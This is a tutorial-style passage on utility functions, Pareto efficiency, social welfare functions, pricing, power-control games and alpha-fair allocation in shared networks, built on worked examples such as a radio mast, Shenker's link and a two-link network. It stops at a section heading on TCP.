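# Utility functions, fairness and social welfare in shared-resource allocation

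## What do utility, efficiency, fairness and social welfare mean when agents share a resource?

Resource allocation is the problem of dividing something limited among parties who all want some of it. Phone users near a radio mast share its bandwidth (the amount of data it can carry per second), farmers along a river share its water, and drivers share road space. Economists worked on such problems long before computers existed, and network engineers took them up when they had to decide how to split a link's capacity. An *agent* is any party that receives a share or makes a choice, whether a person, firm, data connection or piece of software. Multi-agent systems is the branch of computer science that deals with many programs or robots acting at once.

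Judging whether an allocation is good requires a number for how well each agent does and a rule for combining those numbers. Changing either can change which allocation is best, even if the shared resource, such as a river or a radio mast, stays the same.

### The setting

An allocation problem starts with a set of agents, a resource and a set of feasible allocations, which are the divisions that are possible. For example, farmers can't draw more water than the river carries. Some resources, such as a cake, can be divided as finely as anyone likes, while others, such as a book, can only be allocated whole (Endriss, 2010, *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*). A divisible resource can also be treated as a set of whole units. Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues do this in *Welfare Engineering in Practice*, where they divide a river's flow into 100 units of one percent each.

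The last ingredient is a utility function for each agent, which turns an allocation into a number, called utility, that measures how good the outcome is for that agent. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) lists the usual choices. Utility can equal the amount received, or a fixed multiple of it, as when each unit brings in the same money. When returns diminish, a concave function fits better, meaning one where each further unit adds no more than the unit before it. For example, the water that saves a crop on a dry field would do very little on a wet one. The square root is a standard concave function. Under it, the first 100 units give a utility of 10, and another 100 add only about 4.

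Fair-division theory usually assumes that an agent cares only about its own share. This assumption fits water better than roads, where a driver's journey time depends on the other drivers on the same route.

Utility numbers may also contain more information than people's preferences do. Endriss points out that someone can prefer chocolate to strawberries, and strawberries to potatoes, without there being any fact about how many times stronger one preference is than the other. Comparing one person's liking for chocolate with another's for pumpkin pie is even harder. Most of the theory uses the numbers anyway because they are convenient.

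### Total output and total utility

In this example, a radio mast serves two users. The near user would receive 100 megabits per second if the mast served it all the time, and the far user, whose signal is weaker, would receive only 25. The mast can split its time between them in any proportion, and each user's utility is the square root of its data rate.

| Time for near user | Time for far user | Near rate | Far rate | Total output | Total utility | Lower utility |
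|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 64% | 36% | 64 | 9 | 73 | 11 | 3 |
| 20% | 80% | 20 | 20 | 40 | 8.9 | 4.5 |

Total output is the sum of the raw amounts, here the data rates. Total utility is the sum of the agents' utilities, and it would equal total output if utility were just the data rate. Serving only the near user gives the higher total output, 100 against 73, but the 64/36 split gives the higher total utility, 11 against 10. Under the split, the near user's rate falls from 100 to 64, a loss of 2 units of utility, while the far user's rate rises from 0 to 9, a gain of 3. Alpha-fairness, a family of objectives with an adjustable curve, builds on this effect.

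Shenker (1995) argued in *Fundamental Design Issues for the Future Internet* that engineers should judge a network only by how well it serves its users' applications, not by figures such as utilisation or dropped packets. In one of Shenker's examples, two clients send traffic at the same average rate over a single link. The delay-sensitive client's utility is 4 minus twice its average delay, and the tolerant client's is 4 minus its average delay.

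If the link handles packets in order of arrival, both clients wait 2 time units on average, so the sensitive client's utility is 0 and the tolerant client's is 2. If the sensitive client's packets always go first, its average delay drops to 4/3 and the tolerant client's rises to 8/3. Both utilities are then 4/3, so total utility rises from 2 to 8/3, although the tolerant client is worse off. The link carries the same traffic under both schedules and the average delay across the two clients stays at 2, so the usual network statistics give no reason to prefer either schedule.

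Adding utilities this way assumes that a unit of utility means the same thing for both clients. Shenker states this assumption explicitly and suggests interpreting utility as what a user would be willing to pay.

### Pareto efficiency

Pareto efficiency avoids that assumption. An allocation is Pareto efficient when no agent can gain unless another loses. Suppose the mast gives the near user 64 percent of its time and sits idle for the rest. The rates are 64 and 0, which is inefficient because the far user could get 9 in the idle time without lowering the near user's rate. We can tell this by comparing each agent's own outcomes, without weighing one agent's gain against another's loss.

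Pareto efficiency rules out too few allocations. Every split that uses all of the mast's time is efficient, including the two that leave one user with nothing. Endriss calls the criterion "very weak" because giving everything to one agent is efficient whenever that agent always wants more. It also doesn't help us choose between Shenker's two schedules, since switching between them in either direction helps one client and hurts the other.

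Any allocation with the greatest possible total utility is Pareto efficient, because a change that helped someone and hurt nobody would raise the total. *Whoever Said Money Won't Solve All Your Problems?* (2025) notes that an efficient allocation need not have the greatest total utility. In the radio mast example, the split with equal rates is efficient, but its total utility is only 8.9, which is below the maximum.

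Efficiency still matters, because a fair allocation can waste the resource. *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2025) describes the allocation in which every agent receives nothing. No agent envies another, but the whole resource is wasted.

### Social welfare functions

Choosing among the efficient allocations takes a further criterion. A social welfare function is a rule that turns the list of all agents' utilities into one number, and the allocation with the highest number wins. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, write the task as

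$$\max\; W(u_1, \dots, u_n) \quad \text{over all feasible allocations,}$$

where $u_i$ is the utility of agent $i$ and $W$ is the social welfare function. Their illustration is medical triage on a fixed budget, with utility in quality-adjusted life years, which are years of life weighted by health. Suppose the budget covers one treatment. Patient A would have 10 such years untreated and 15 with treatment. Patient B would have 1 untreated and 4 with treatment.

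If $W$ is the sum (the utilitarian rule), A gets the treatment, since 15 + 1 is more than 10 + 4. If $W$ is the minimum (the egalitarian rule), B gets it, because the worse-off patient then has 4 years instead of 1. The medical facts and the budget are the same in both cases, so the outcomes differ only because of the choice of $W$.

The sum of utilities can favour a very unequal allocation. Endriss observes that it ranks utilities of 101 and 0 above 50 and 50. The minimum ignores everyone except the worst-off agent, so it gives utilities of 1, 7 and 8 the same score as 1, 3 and 5, although two of the three agents do better in the first case. An allocation that maximises the minimum can therefore be wasteful unless a tie-breaking rule is added. *Maximizing $p$-Mean Social Welfare in the High-Multiplicity Setting* (2026) lists a third standard option, Nash welfare, which is based on multiplying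 utilities instead of adding them.

Some papers, including *Whoever Said Money Won't Solve All Your Problems?*, use "social welfare" to mean only the sum of agents' utilities. In these papers, a claim that a method "maximises social welfare" may mean only that it maximises total utility, regardless of whether the allocation is fair.

Fairness can also be represented outside $W$. Chen and Hooker describe keeping the original objective, such as total benefit, and requiring $W$ to stay above some floor. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) computes a separate fairness score from the agents' payoffs and combines it with total utility, using a weight between 0 and 1.

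### The Pigou-Dalton principle

People who dislike the 101-and-0 verdict mostly share an intuition about transfers, and the Pigou-Dalton principle makes it exact. Move some utility from a better-off agent to a worse-off one, without overshooting the point where they are equal, and leave everyone else alone. Social welfare should not fall. In symbols, if agent $i$ receives an amount $\varepsilon > 0$ from agent $j$, then

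$$W(\dots, u_i + \varepsilon, \dots, u_j - \varepsilon, \dots) \ge W(\dots, u_i, \dots, u_j, \dots) \quad \text{whenever } u_i + \varepsilon \le u_j - \varepsilon.$$

If two agents have utilities of 2 and 6, a transfer of 2 from the better-off agent gives each a utility of 4. This raises the minimum from 2 to 4 but leaves the sum at 8. The sum satisfies the principle because such a transfer never lowers it, but it fails a stricter version that requires the transfer to count as a gain.

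A rule that scores an allocation by its best-off agent fails even the weak version of the principle, since the maximum drops from 6 to 4. Chevaleyre and colleagues defend the rule for cases where several programs pursue their goals and the user needs only one to finish quickly. The principle expresses a moral concern for the worst-off, which does not apply to some software because the worst-off agent is not a person.

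The original argument for the Pigou-Dalton principle was about income. According to the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economics, Dalton's *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes* (1920) adopted Arthur Pigou's idea of total welfare as the sum of individual welfares and assumed that everyone has the same concave utility curve. Moving income from a rich person to a poor one then raises total satisfaction. The modern principle is much more limited because it covers only transfers of utility itself. At the radio mast, changing the rates from 64 and 9 to 20 and 20 lowers the near user's utility by about 3.5 units and raises the far user's by about 1.5. Total utility falls, so the principle gives no guidance on whether the change is worth making.

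Chen and Hooker report that Chateauneuf and Moyes object even to the pure transfer, because narrowing the gap between two agents can widen the gaps between them and others. For example, if three agents have 2, 2 and 8, moving 1 from the third to the first leaves them with 3, 2 and 7, and the second agent is now behind the first instead of level with it. Chateauneuf and Moyes prefer a weaker condition, in which transfers take equally from a whole group at the top and give equally to a whole group at the bottom.

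### Jain's index

Engineers often want one figure for how equal an allocation is. Jain's index is a common choice, and *The Optimization Trilemma* (2026), a paper on decentralised coordination, includes it among its fairness measures. For shares $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it is

$$J = \frac{(x_1 + \dots + x_n)^2}{n\,(x_1^2 + \dots + x_n^2)}.$$

The index runs from $1/n$, when one agent has everything, to 1, when all shares are equal. For the rates 64 and 9, the numerator is 73² = 5,329 and the denominator is 2 × (4,096 + 81) = 8,354, so the index is about 0.64. If $k$ of $n$ agents split the resource equally and the rest get nothing, the index is $k/n$, so a score of 0.1 is as unequal as splitting everything equally among a tenth of the agents.

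The index depends only on proportions. Rates of 20 and 20 score 1, and so do rates of 1 and 1, which makes the index a poor thing to maximise by itself. Which schedule scores as more equal can also depend on whether the engineer measures delay or utility. For Shenker's two clients, arrival-order service gives equal delays, which score 1, but utilities of 0 and 2, which score 0.5. With priority service, the delays score 0.9 and the utilities score 1. Utility is also an awkward input because its zero point is often arbitrary. Adding 10 to both clients' utilities changes nothing about what either client wants, but it raises the utility score for arrival-order service from 0.5 to 0.99.

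Chen and Hooker also caution that equality and fairness are different concepts, even where they are closely related. An agent that needs twice as much, or paid twice as much, may have a fair claim to a larger share.

### Who does the choosing

So far we have assumed a planner who knows the utilities, picks the allocation and can impose it. Often no such planner exists. Drivers choose their own routes, for example, and farmers open their own sluices. Chevaleyre and colleagues stress that an analyst must say what the designer controls. An auction site sets the rules but does not control the bidders. A game studio programming a squad of patrolling characters controls both the rules and the characters, so it can build in whatever behaviour gives the best result.

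When agents choose for themselves, the standard prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. The outcome need not be good for anyone. The reference article *Nash equilibrium* traces the general definition to John Nash's 1951 paper "Non-Cooperative Games". In it, Nash proved that every game with a finite set of actions has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random among their actions.

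On Shenker's link, a planner who maximizes total utility gives priority to the delay-sensitive client and gets 8/3. Suppose instead that each client can choose high or low priority at no charge, and that packets in the same class are served in order of arrival. High priority shortens a client's delay whatever the other client picks, so both choose it, and the link serves all packets in order of arrival. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither client can gain by switching to low priority alone. Its total utility is 2, less than the planner's 8/3.

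## How is a payoff built from a reward and a cost?

Both clients on Shenker's link chose high priority because it was free. Suppose the link's owner charges 1 unit of utility for it. High priority shortens a client's average delay by 2/3 of a time unit, whatever the other client does. This reduction is worth only 2/3 to the tolerant client, so that client chooses low priority. The delay-sensitive client loses twice as much from each unit of delay, so the reduction is worth 4/3 to it and it pays the charge. Its packets then go first, as in the planner's schedule, although each client has maximized only its own payoff.

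Subtracting a cost from a benefit is the usual way to build a payoff. In general form,

$$u_i = \text{reward}(x_i) - \text{cost}(x_i, x_{-i}),$$

where $x_i$ is the amount agent $i$ takes, or the effort it makes, and $x_{-i}$ stands for the choices of all the other agents. The others appear in the cost because a shared resource often gets worse as more agents use it. In some models the other agents reduce the reward instead, as radio interference does when it spoils a phone's signal.

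### Common rewards and costs

The reward is often a data rate, or a function of one. *Energy-Efficient Resource Allocation in Wireless Networks* (Meshkati, Poor and Schwartz, 2007) surveys payoffs for phones that choose their transmit power. One common choice is $\zeta \log(1+\gamma) - cp$, where $p$ is the transmit power, $\gamma$ is the ratio of the phone's signal to the interference and noise at the receiver, and $\zeta$ is a constant for each phone. The logarithm tracks the rate the channel can carry. A phone that maximised this reward alone would always transmit at full power, so designers subtract a cost of $c$ per unit of power.

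If an agent needs a certain amount and has no use for more, the reward can measure how much of that demand it has met. A farmer who needs 30 units of water gains nothing from the 31st. Meshkati and colleagues describe a model by Koskie and Gajic in which each phone has a target signal ratio $\gamma^{tar}$ and minimises $bp + c(\gamma^{tar} - \gamma)^2$. The squared term penalises overshooting the target as much as falling short by the same amount, so a phone has no reason to exceed its target and interfere with its neighbours' signals.

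For robots, the reward is often the value of a finished task. Yang (2023), in *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics*, notes that a robot can estimate the utility of an action internally, but only inexactly, because sensors are noisy and surroundings change. Two robots with the same formula may therefore rank the same tasks differently.

The usual costs are energy, delay, money and congestion. A driver who joins a congested road is delayed by the cars already there and also delays the cars behind. The driver's own payoff includes only their own delay, and congestion tolls are meant to add the delay they cause others. Designers of learning agents sometimes also subtract a penalty for unequal results.

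### The cost coefficient

A cost can be subtracted from a reward only if both are in the same unit. If a task is worth 10 points and uses 30 joules, the designer has to convert the energy to points before subtracting it. To do this, the designer multiplies the energy by a coefficient, $c$, which is the number of points a joule is worth.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a nearby parcel, worth 6 points and requiring 10 joules, or a distant one, worth 10 points and requiring 30 joules. The payoffs are $6 - 10c$ and $10 - 30c$, where the coefficient $c$ converts joules into points. At $c = 0.1$ the payoffs are 5 and 7, so the robot takes the distant parcel. At $c = 0.3$ they are 3 and 1, so it takes the nearby one. At $c = 0.7$ both are negative, so it stays where it is. Only $c$ differs between the three cases, so the robot's choice changes because of $c$ alone.

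Sometimes the coefficient can be taken from a market price, such as the price of electricity for a robot that runs on mains power. For a robot far from a charger, a joule is worth whatever the robot could do with it later, which depends on tasks that nobody has assigned yet. Other trade-offs have no market price. A school board that decides how much to spend on earthquake-proofing is trading money against children's lives, even if it never writes down the rate.

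Writing the rate down at least lets people argue about it and test how much it matters. The robot's choice changes only at $c = 0.2$ and $c = 0.6$, so a designer who is sure the right value lies between 0.3 and 0.5 doesn't need a more precise one.

Multiplying one robot's whole payoff by ten doesn't change that robot's choices, but it gives the robot ten times as much weight when payoffs are added to get total utility.

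Dividing the reward by the cost avoids the coefficient, but the ratio imposes its own trade-off between the two. The nearby parcel yields 0.6 points per joule and the distant one 0.33, so a robot that maximises points per joule takes the nearby parcel even when energy hardly matters.

### What an agent asks for at a given price

The standard example in network engineering uses a logarithmic reward and a price per unit:

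$$u = w \log x - p\,x.$$

Here $x$ is the capacity an agent gets, $w$ is the weight it places on capacity, and $p$ is the price per unit. Each further unit adds about $w/x$ to the reward, an amount that shrinks as $x$ grows, and adds $p$ to the cost. The agent asks for more capacity until these two amounts are equal, at $x = w/p$.

Suppose two agents with weights 1 and 2 share a link of capacity 1. At price $p$, they request $1/p$ and $2/p$, for a total of $3/p$. The link clears when total requests equal its capacity, so the clearing price is 3 and the agents receive 1/3 and 2/3. The operator can find this price without knowing the weights, by raising it when requests exceed capacity and lowering it when some capacity is idle.

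| Weights | Price | Requests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 1/3 and 2/3 | Link exactly full |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 1/2 and 1/2 | Link exactly full |
| 2 and 4 | 6 | 1/3 and 2/3 | Link exactly full |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 1/4 and 1/2 | A quarter of the link idle |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1/2 and 1 | Requests exceed capacity by 1/2 |

When the first agent's weight doubles, the second agent's share falls from 2/3 to 1/2, even though its own weight is unchanged. Doubling both weights doubles the price and leaves the shares as they were. Changing the price scales both requests by the same factor, so the second agent still asks for twice as much as the first. To equalise the shares through prices alone, the operator would have to charge the agents differently, for example 2 per unit for the first and 4 for the second.

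With a logarithmic reward, an agent of weight $w$ asks for $w/p$ units at price $p$. It therefore spends exactly $w$ at any price, so its weight is also its budget.

The calculation assumes that each agent takes the price as given. That is a strong assumption with only two agents, since either could lower the price by asking for less. If it holds, the clearing price also gives the split with the largest total reward, and a similar result holds for prices across a whole network.

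### Real costs and transfers

The two agents in the example pay 1 and 2, so the fees total 3. Whether to subtract that 3 from social welfare depends on who receives it. A fee is a transfer, because the link's owner gains what the agents lose. If the owner counts, and a unit of money is worth the same to everyone, the two cancel out. Total utility is then the sum of the rewards, $\log(1/3) + 2\log(2/3)$, or about −1.91. If only the two agents count, it is about −4.91. (Both numbers are negative because the logarithm of a share below 1 is negative. Only the differences between outcomes mean anything here.)

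If the 3 per unit were the cost of the electricity needed to carry the traffic, the agents would make the same requests. But the total of 3 would be a loss no matter who did the accounting, because nobody receives the energy that a machine has used.

Whether a price is a fee or a real cost can determine whether unused capacity is wasted. At a price of 4, the agents leave a quarter of the link idle. If the 4 is a fee, that quarter is wasted, because the agents could use it at no cost to anyone. If each unit of traffic burns electricity worth 4, the agents are right to leave it idle, because the electricity would cost more than they would gain.

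It also determines whether the charge on Shenker's link was beneficial. With a charge of 1, the sensitive client's payoff is 1/3 and the tolerant client's is 4/3. Their total is 5/3, less than the 2 they had when priority was free. Adding the 1 that the owner collects brings the total to 8/3, the most a planner could achieve. If the owner gives that 1 to the tolerant client, the clients' payoffs become 1/3 and 7/3, both higher than the 0 and 2 they had without the charge.

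In software, a designer can write a charge into programs' payoffs to steer them. Nobody pays or receives anything, so the charge is neither a real cost nor a transfer. The programs should count it when they choose, but the designer should leave it out when measuring how well the system did.

### The power-control game

Saraydar, Mandayam and Goodman (2002), in *Efficient power control via pricing in wireless data networks*, studied what happens when phones that share a base station each choose their own transmit power. More power gets more of a phone's data through, but it drains the battery and adds interference for everyone else. The utility is the number of bits that arrive correctly for each joule spent:

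$$u_k = \frac{R_k\, f(\gamma_k)}{p_k}, \qquad \gamma_k = \frac{p_k h_k}{\sigma^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \ne k} p_j h_j}.$$

Phone $k$ transmits at rate $R_k$ with power $p_k$, and $f$ is the fraction of packets that arrive intact. It is close to zero when the signal is weak, rises steeply as the signal strengthens, and levels off at 1. In the signal ratio $\gamma_k$, $h_k$ is the fraction of the phone's power that reaches the base station, $\sigma^2$ is background noise, and a larger $N$ means the receiver filters out other phones better.

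If the other phones hold their power fixed, a phone's signal ratio rises in proportion to its own power. Maximising bits per joule then means maximising $f(\gamma)/\gamma$, and the best ratio solves $f(\gamma) = \gamma f'(\gamma)$. An extra 1 percent of power raises the number of intact packets by more than 1 percent below that ratio and by less than 1 percent above it. The solution depends only on features of the signal such as packet size and coding, so the target ratio is the same for every phone. A phone that can't reach it transmits at full power. Meshkati and colleagues report that the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

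This equilibrium is not Pareto efficient, because every phone would get more bits per joule if they all reduced their power slightly. Each phone is at the peak of its own curve, so a slight cut in its own power barely changes its bits per joule, while the other phones' cuts reduce the interference it receives.

In an invented example of this effect, two identical phones have $R = 1$, $h = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $N = 2$. The fraction of intact packets is $f(\gamma) = \gamma^2/(1+\gamma^2)$, for which the best ratio is 1. At equilibrium, both phones transmit at power 2. The last two columns are net of a charge of 0.118 per unit of power.

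| Power of A, B | A's bits per joule | B's bits per joule | A after charge | B after charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1, 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1, 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Both phones deliver more intact packets for the energy they use when both transmit at power 1, even though only 31 percent of packets arrive intact instead of 50 percent. Without the charge, they won't stay at power 1, because a phone that goes back to power 2 alone raises its payoff from 0.31 to 0.32.

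The remedy in Saraydar and colleagues is to give each phone the payoff

$$\tilde{u}_k = \frac{R_k\, f(\gamma_k)}{p_k} - c_k\, p_k.$$

The base station broadcasts the price, and each phone still maximises its own payoff. The phones settle at lower power than they would without the charge, and every user gets more bits per joule. In the invented example, with a charge of 0.118, each phone's best reply to power 1 is also power 1, and its bits per joule rise from 0.25 to 0.31.

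The coefficient here represents the interference that a phone causes to others. It can't be the price of battery energy, because the utility already divides by power. Every user's gain is measured in bits per joule, before the charge is subtracted. In the table, each phone's payoff after the charge is 0.19, less than the 0.25 it had when power was free. That doesn't matter if the charge is only a number in the phone's software, but if users really paid it and got nothing back, they could fairly complain that the scheme had made them worse off.

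Saraydar and colleagues found the charge especially helpful when the system is heavily loaded. The same is true in the invented case. If interference counts for 0.8 of the other phone's power instead of half, the phones keep raising their power in response to each other until both reach 5. They then get 0.10 bits per joule, while the best common power, about 0.8, would give them 0.24. But the charge has to be roughly right, because a very high one would make the phones transmit so weakly that almost nothing got through.

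### Judging fairness by the cost imposed on others

The charge on power makes each phone's payoff reflect the harm the phone does to the others. In *Flow Rate Fairness* (2007), Briscoe argued that engineers should also judge fairness by the harm done to others. The paper criticized the practice of calling a network fair when all the flows through a busy link get equal rates. A flow is a single transfer of data between two applications. TCP, the protocol behind most Internet traffic at the time, gave competing flows roughly equal rates.

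Briscoe objects that a rate measures neither benefit nor cost. A bit in a text message may be worth ten orders of magnitude more to its user than a bit of video. The cost of sending at a given rate depends on how busy the link is, because sending over a full link holds other users back, while sending over an idle one takes nothing from them.

Briscoe instead proposes measuring congestion volume, roughly the amount of a user's data that the network has to drop because a link is too full. Suppose two users send 200 and 300 kilobits per second into a link that can carry 450. The link drops the excess 50 out of 500, or 10 percent. Over half a second the users send 100 and 150 kilobits, so their congestion volumes are 10 and 15 kilobits.

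Congestion volume is also harder to cheat. If a link gives every flow the same rate, a user who opens nine flows against a neighbour's one gets 90 percent of the capacity. A user can also gain by keeping flows running for longer than others, since the rates don't depend on past use. Splitting traffic doesn't reduce congestion volume. If the faster user in the example divides its 300 kilobits per second into three flows of 100, each causes 5 kilobits of congestion, so the total is still 15.

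If users were accountable for the congestion they cause, each would choose the rate that maximises benefit minus cost, as the agents with logarithmic rewards did. Shares of 1/3 and 2/3 would then count as fair, because the agent with twice the capacity bears twice the cost. Briscoe would base the cost coefficient on the price of congestion, which in a competitive market should equal the cost of adding enough capacity to relieve it. A provider could charge a flat fee that covers a limited congestion volume, instead of billing customers for each burst of traffic.

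Floyd and Allman (2008) gave the best reply a year later, in *Comments on the Usefulness of Simple Best-Effort Traffic*. They say that Briscoe's paper prompted theirs, though they don't offer it as a rebuttal. They defend roughly equal flow rates as a simple and tolerable rule for ordinary traffic, without claiming it is the best possible one. Computers at the ends of a connection can follow it by themselves, and it gives every user a reasonable chance of some bandwidth. Charging for congestion would probably need routers that mark traffic, enforcement near both ends of a connection, and new contracts between providers.

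Floyd and Allman also object to the goal. Briscoe summarises real-world fairness as "you get what you pay for", and they doubt that most people want the Internet to run on that principle. If a network measures utility by willingness to pay, users with more money could starve users with less whenever links are busy. Briscoe allows for other views of fairness inside an organisation. A university could give every student an equal share, but its total share would still depend on what it pays.

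Briscoe has the stronger argument on measurement. Floyd and Allman accept that users can game the system and that engineers don't agree on what counts as a flow. Their objection about money is harder to answer. In the logarithmic example, the agent with weight 2 gets twice as much capacity because it is willing to spend twice as much. It may need the capacity more, or it may just be richer, but it causes the same congestion either way.

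## How does the shape of a utility function make an allocation fairer?

In the logarithmic example, the agent with weight 2 got twice as much capacity as the agent with weight 1. If both weights are 1, each agent gets half. The split is equal because the logarithm is concave, even though the payoffs include no term for equality. A square root, which is also concave, would give the same equal split.

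Suppose a planner hands out units one at a time, each to the agent whose utility it raises most. If utility is the square root of the amount received, another unit adds 0.41 for an agent with 1 unit but only 0.24 for an agent with 4, so the planner gives it to the agent with less. If utility equals the amount received, the unit adds 1 for either agent, and the planner has no reason to prefer one. If utility is the square of the amount, which is a convex function, the unit adds 3 for the agent with 1 and 9 for the agent with 4, so the planner keeps giving to whoever is already ahead.

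But a concave function doesn't guarantee equal shares. A second of the radio mast's time delivers four times as much data to the near user as to the far one, so a planner who maximises the sum of square roots still gives the near user a higher rate. How far the planner moves towards equality depends on how sharply the function bends.

### The alpha-fair family

Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, introduced a family of functions in which one parameter sets the bend. They wanted computers to share Internet links fairly without help from the routers in between, and they needed a definition of fairness that could compromise between protecting small users and filling the links. Their function is

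$$U_\alpha(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} & \text{if } \alpha \neq 1, \\[2mm] \log x & \text{if } \alpha = 1, \end{cases}$$

and the planner chooses the feasible allocation with the largest sum of $U_\alpha(x_i)$.

The formula's slope is $x^{-\alpha}$ for every value of $\alpha$. The slope is the value of a little more to an agent who already has $x$. If one agent has a quarter of what another has, a little more is worth $4^\alpha$ times as much to the poorer agent. That factor is 1 at $\alpha = 0$, 2 at $\alpha = 1/2$, 4 at $\alpha = 1$ and 16 at $\alpha = 2$. The square root belongs to the family, since $\alpha = 1/2$ gives $2\sqrt{x}$ and doubling every agent's utility doesn't change which allocation is best.

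The logarithm covers the case $\alpha = 1$ because it is the only function whose slope is $1/x$, apart from an added constant. *On the Aloha throughput-fairness tradeoff* (2016) notes that economists use a shifted version, $(x^{1-\alpha}-1)/(1-\alpha)$, which they call isoelastic utility. This version approaches $\log x$ as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and the shift does not affect the planner's choice.

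Four values of $\alpha$ have names of their own.

| $\alpha$ | What the planner does | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Maximises the sum of the shares | Maximum total output |
| 1 | Maximises the sum of their logarithms | Proportional fairness |
| 2 | Minimises the sum of $1/x_i$ | Minimum potential delay |
| $\infty$ | Raises the smallest share first | Max-min fairness |

Maximising a sum of logarithms also maximises the product of the shares, so $\alpha = 1$ gives the highest Nash welfare when utility equals the share. The name that *Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) uses for $\alpha = 2$ comes from file transfers. A file of size 1 takes time $1/x$ at rate $x$, so the planner minimises total transfer time.

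If one agent has a share of 1 and another has 1.1, a small increase is worth almost 14,000 times as much to the first agent when $\alpha = 100$. As $\alpha$ grows, almost any gain for the agent with the smallest share eventually outweighs the losses of agents whose shares stay larger. Mo and Walrand prove that as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the allocation approaches the max-min fair one, in which no agent can get more without taking from an agent whose share is equal or smaller.

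Other fields now use the same formula. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations* (2024) applies it to the benefits energy users receive, and *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) makes it the shared objective for a team of learning agents.

### The exchange rate between two agents

The parameter also sets an exchange rate. Suppose agent $i$ has less than agent $j$. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) shows that the planner would accept a loss to agent $j$ of

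$$\left(\frac{u_j}{u_i}\right)^{\alpha}$$

units for each unit that agent $i$ gains, with total welfare unchanged. Here $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the amounts to which the planner applies the alpha-fair function. The rate holds for small changes, because the ratio itself shifts as the two agents move closer together.

The planner then compares this acceptable loss with the loss that is physically necessary. At the mast, giving the far user one more megabit takes 4 megabits from the near user. The planner keeps shifting time to the far user while the acceptable loss is above 4, and stops when $(x_{\text{near}}/x_{\text{far}})^\alpha = 4$. At that point the near user's rate is $4^{1/\alpha}$ times the far user's.

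With the square root the ratio is 16, so the rates are 80 and 5. Their total utility is 11.2, slightly better than the 11 for rates of 64 and 9. At $\alpha = 1$ the mast splits its time equally and the rates are 50 and 12.5. At $\alpha = 2$ they are 33.3 and 16.7, and as $\alpha$ goes to infinity both approach 20. It isn't obvious which exchange rate suits a given application, and choosing one is a separate problem.

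### Two links and three flows

The standard network example has two links, each of capacity 1. One long flow crosses both links, and each link also carries one short flow. If the long flow's rate is $x$, the planner gives each short flow the remaining $1 - x$, because idle capacity helps nobody.

In *Principles of resource allocation in networks*, Shah and Wischik describe a computing version with the same feasible allocations. Two machines can each handle a fixed number of jobs per second. Some jobs need both machines in turn, and the others need only one.

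A small increase in $x$ takes the same amount from both short flows. The planner stops when the gain to the long flow equals the two losses together:

$$x^{-\alpha} = 2(1-x)^{-\alpha}.$$

Rearranging gives $(1-x)/x = 2^{1/\alpha}$, so

$$x = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{1/\alpha}}.$$

| $\alpha$ | Long flow | Each short flow | Total output | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.818 |
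| 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1.667 | 0.926 |
| 2 | 0.414 | 0.586 | 1.586 | 0.977 |
| 5 | 0.465 | 0.535 | 1.535 | 0.996 |
| $\infty$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

At $\alpha = 0$ the long flow gets nothing, because each unit it carries displaces two units of other traffic. Raising $\alpha$ increases its share and lowers total output, although in some other networks a larger $\alpha$ raises total output. Most of the increase in the long flow's share happens at small $\alpha$. Going from 0 to 1 gives it a third of each link, while going from 2 to infinity adds less than a tenth of a link.

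Mo and Walrand say that people disagree about which allocation is fair here. With equal rates, the long flow uses half of both links, or 1 unit of capacity in total, while each short flow uses half a unit. At $\alpha = 1$, the long flow carries half as much data as a short one, and each of the three flows uses 2/3 of a unit of capacity. Someone who wants agents to receive equal rates will prefer the last row of the table, while someone who wants them to use equal capacity will prefer $\alpha = 1$. Briscoe and the defenders of equal flow rates have a similar dispute.

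### A test for proposed changes

Mo and Walrand's own definition of fairness doesn't mention utility. A feasible allocation $x^*$ is fair, for weights $p_i$ and a given $\alpha$, if every other feasible allocation $x$ satisfies

$$\sum_i p_i\, \frac{x_i - x_i^*}{(x_i^*)^{\alpha}} \le 0.$$

With equal weights and $\alpha = 1$, each term is an agent's percentage change. An allocation is then proportionally fair if no alternative gives total percentage gains that exceed total percentage losses.

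If the flows on the two links move from equal rates of 1/2 to 1/3 for the long flow and 2/3 for each short one, the long flow loses 33 percent and each short flow gains 33 percent. These changes add up to +33 percent, so equal rates are not proportionally fair. In the reverse move, the long flow gains 50 percent and each short flow loses 25 percent, which adds up to zero. Every other move from 1/3 and 2/3 that keeps both links full also adds up to zero, and moves that leave capacity idle add up to less than zero.

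The definition picks out exactly the allocations that maximise the weighted sum of alpha-fair utilities. The slope of agent $i$'s weighted utility at $x^*$ is $p_i/(x_i^*)^\alpha$, so the sum in the definition estimates the change in total utility from moving to another allocation, treating each slope as constant. If the estimate is positive for some alternative, a small step towards that alternative raises total utility, so $x^*$ isn't the maximum. If the estimate is never positive, no alternative is better, because a concave curve never rises above its tangent, so the true change can't exceed the estimate. The argument requires that any mixture of two feasible allocations is also feasible, which is true when agents share links.

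### TCP and the value of alpha

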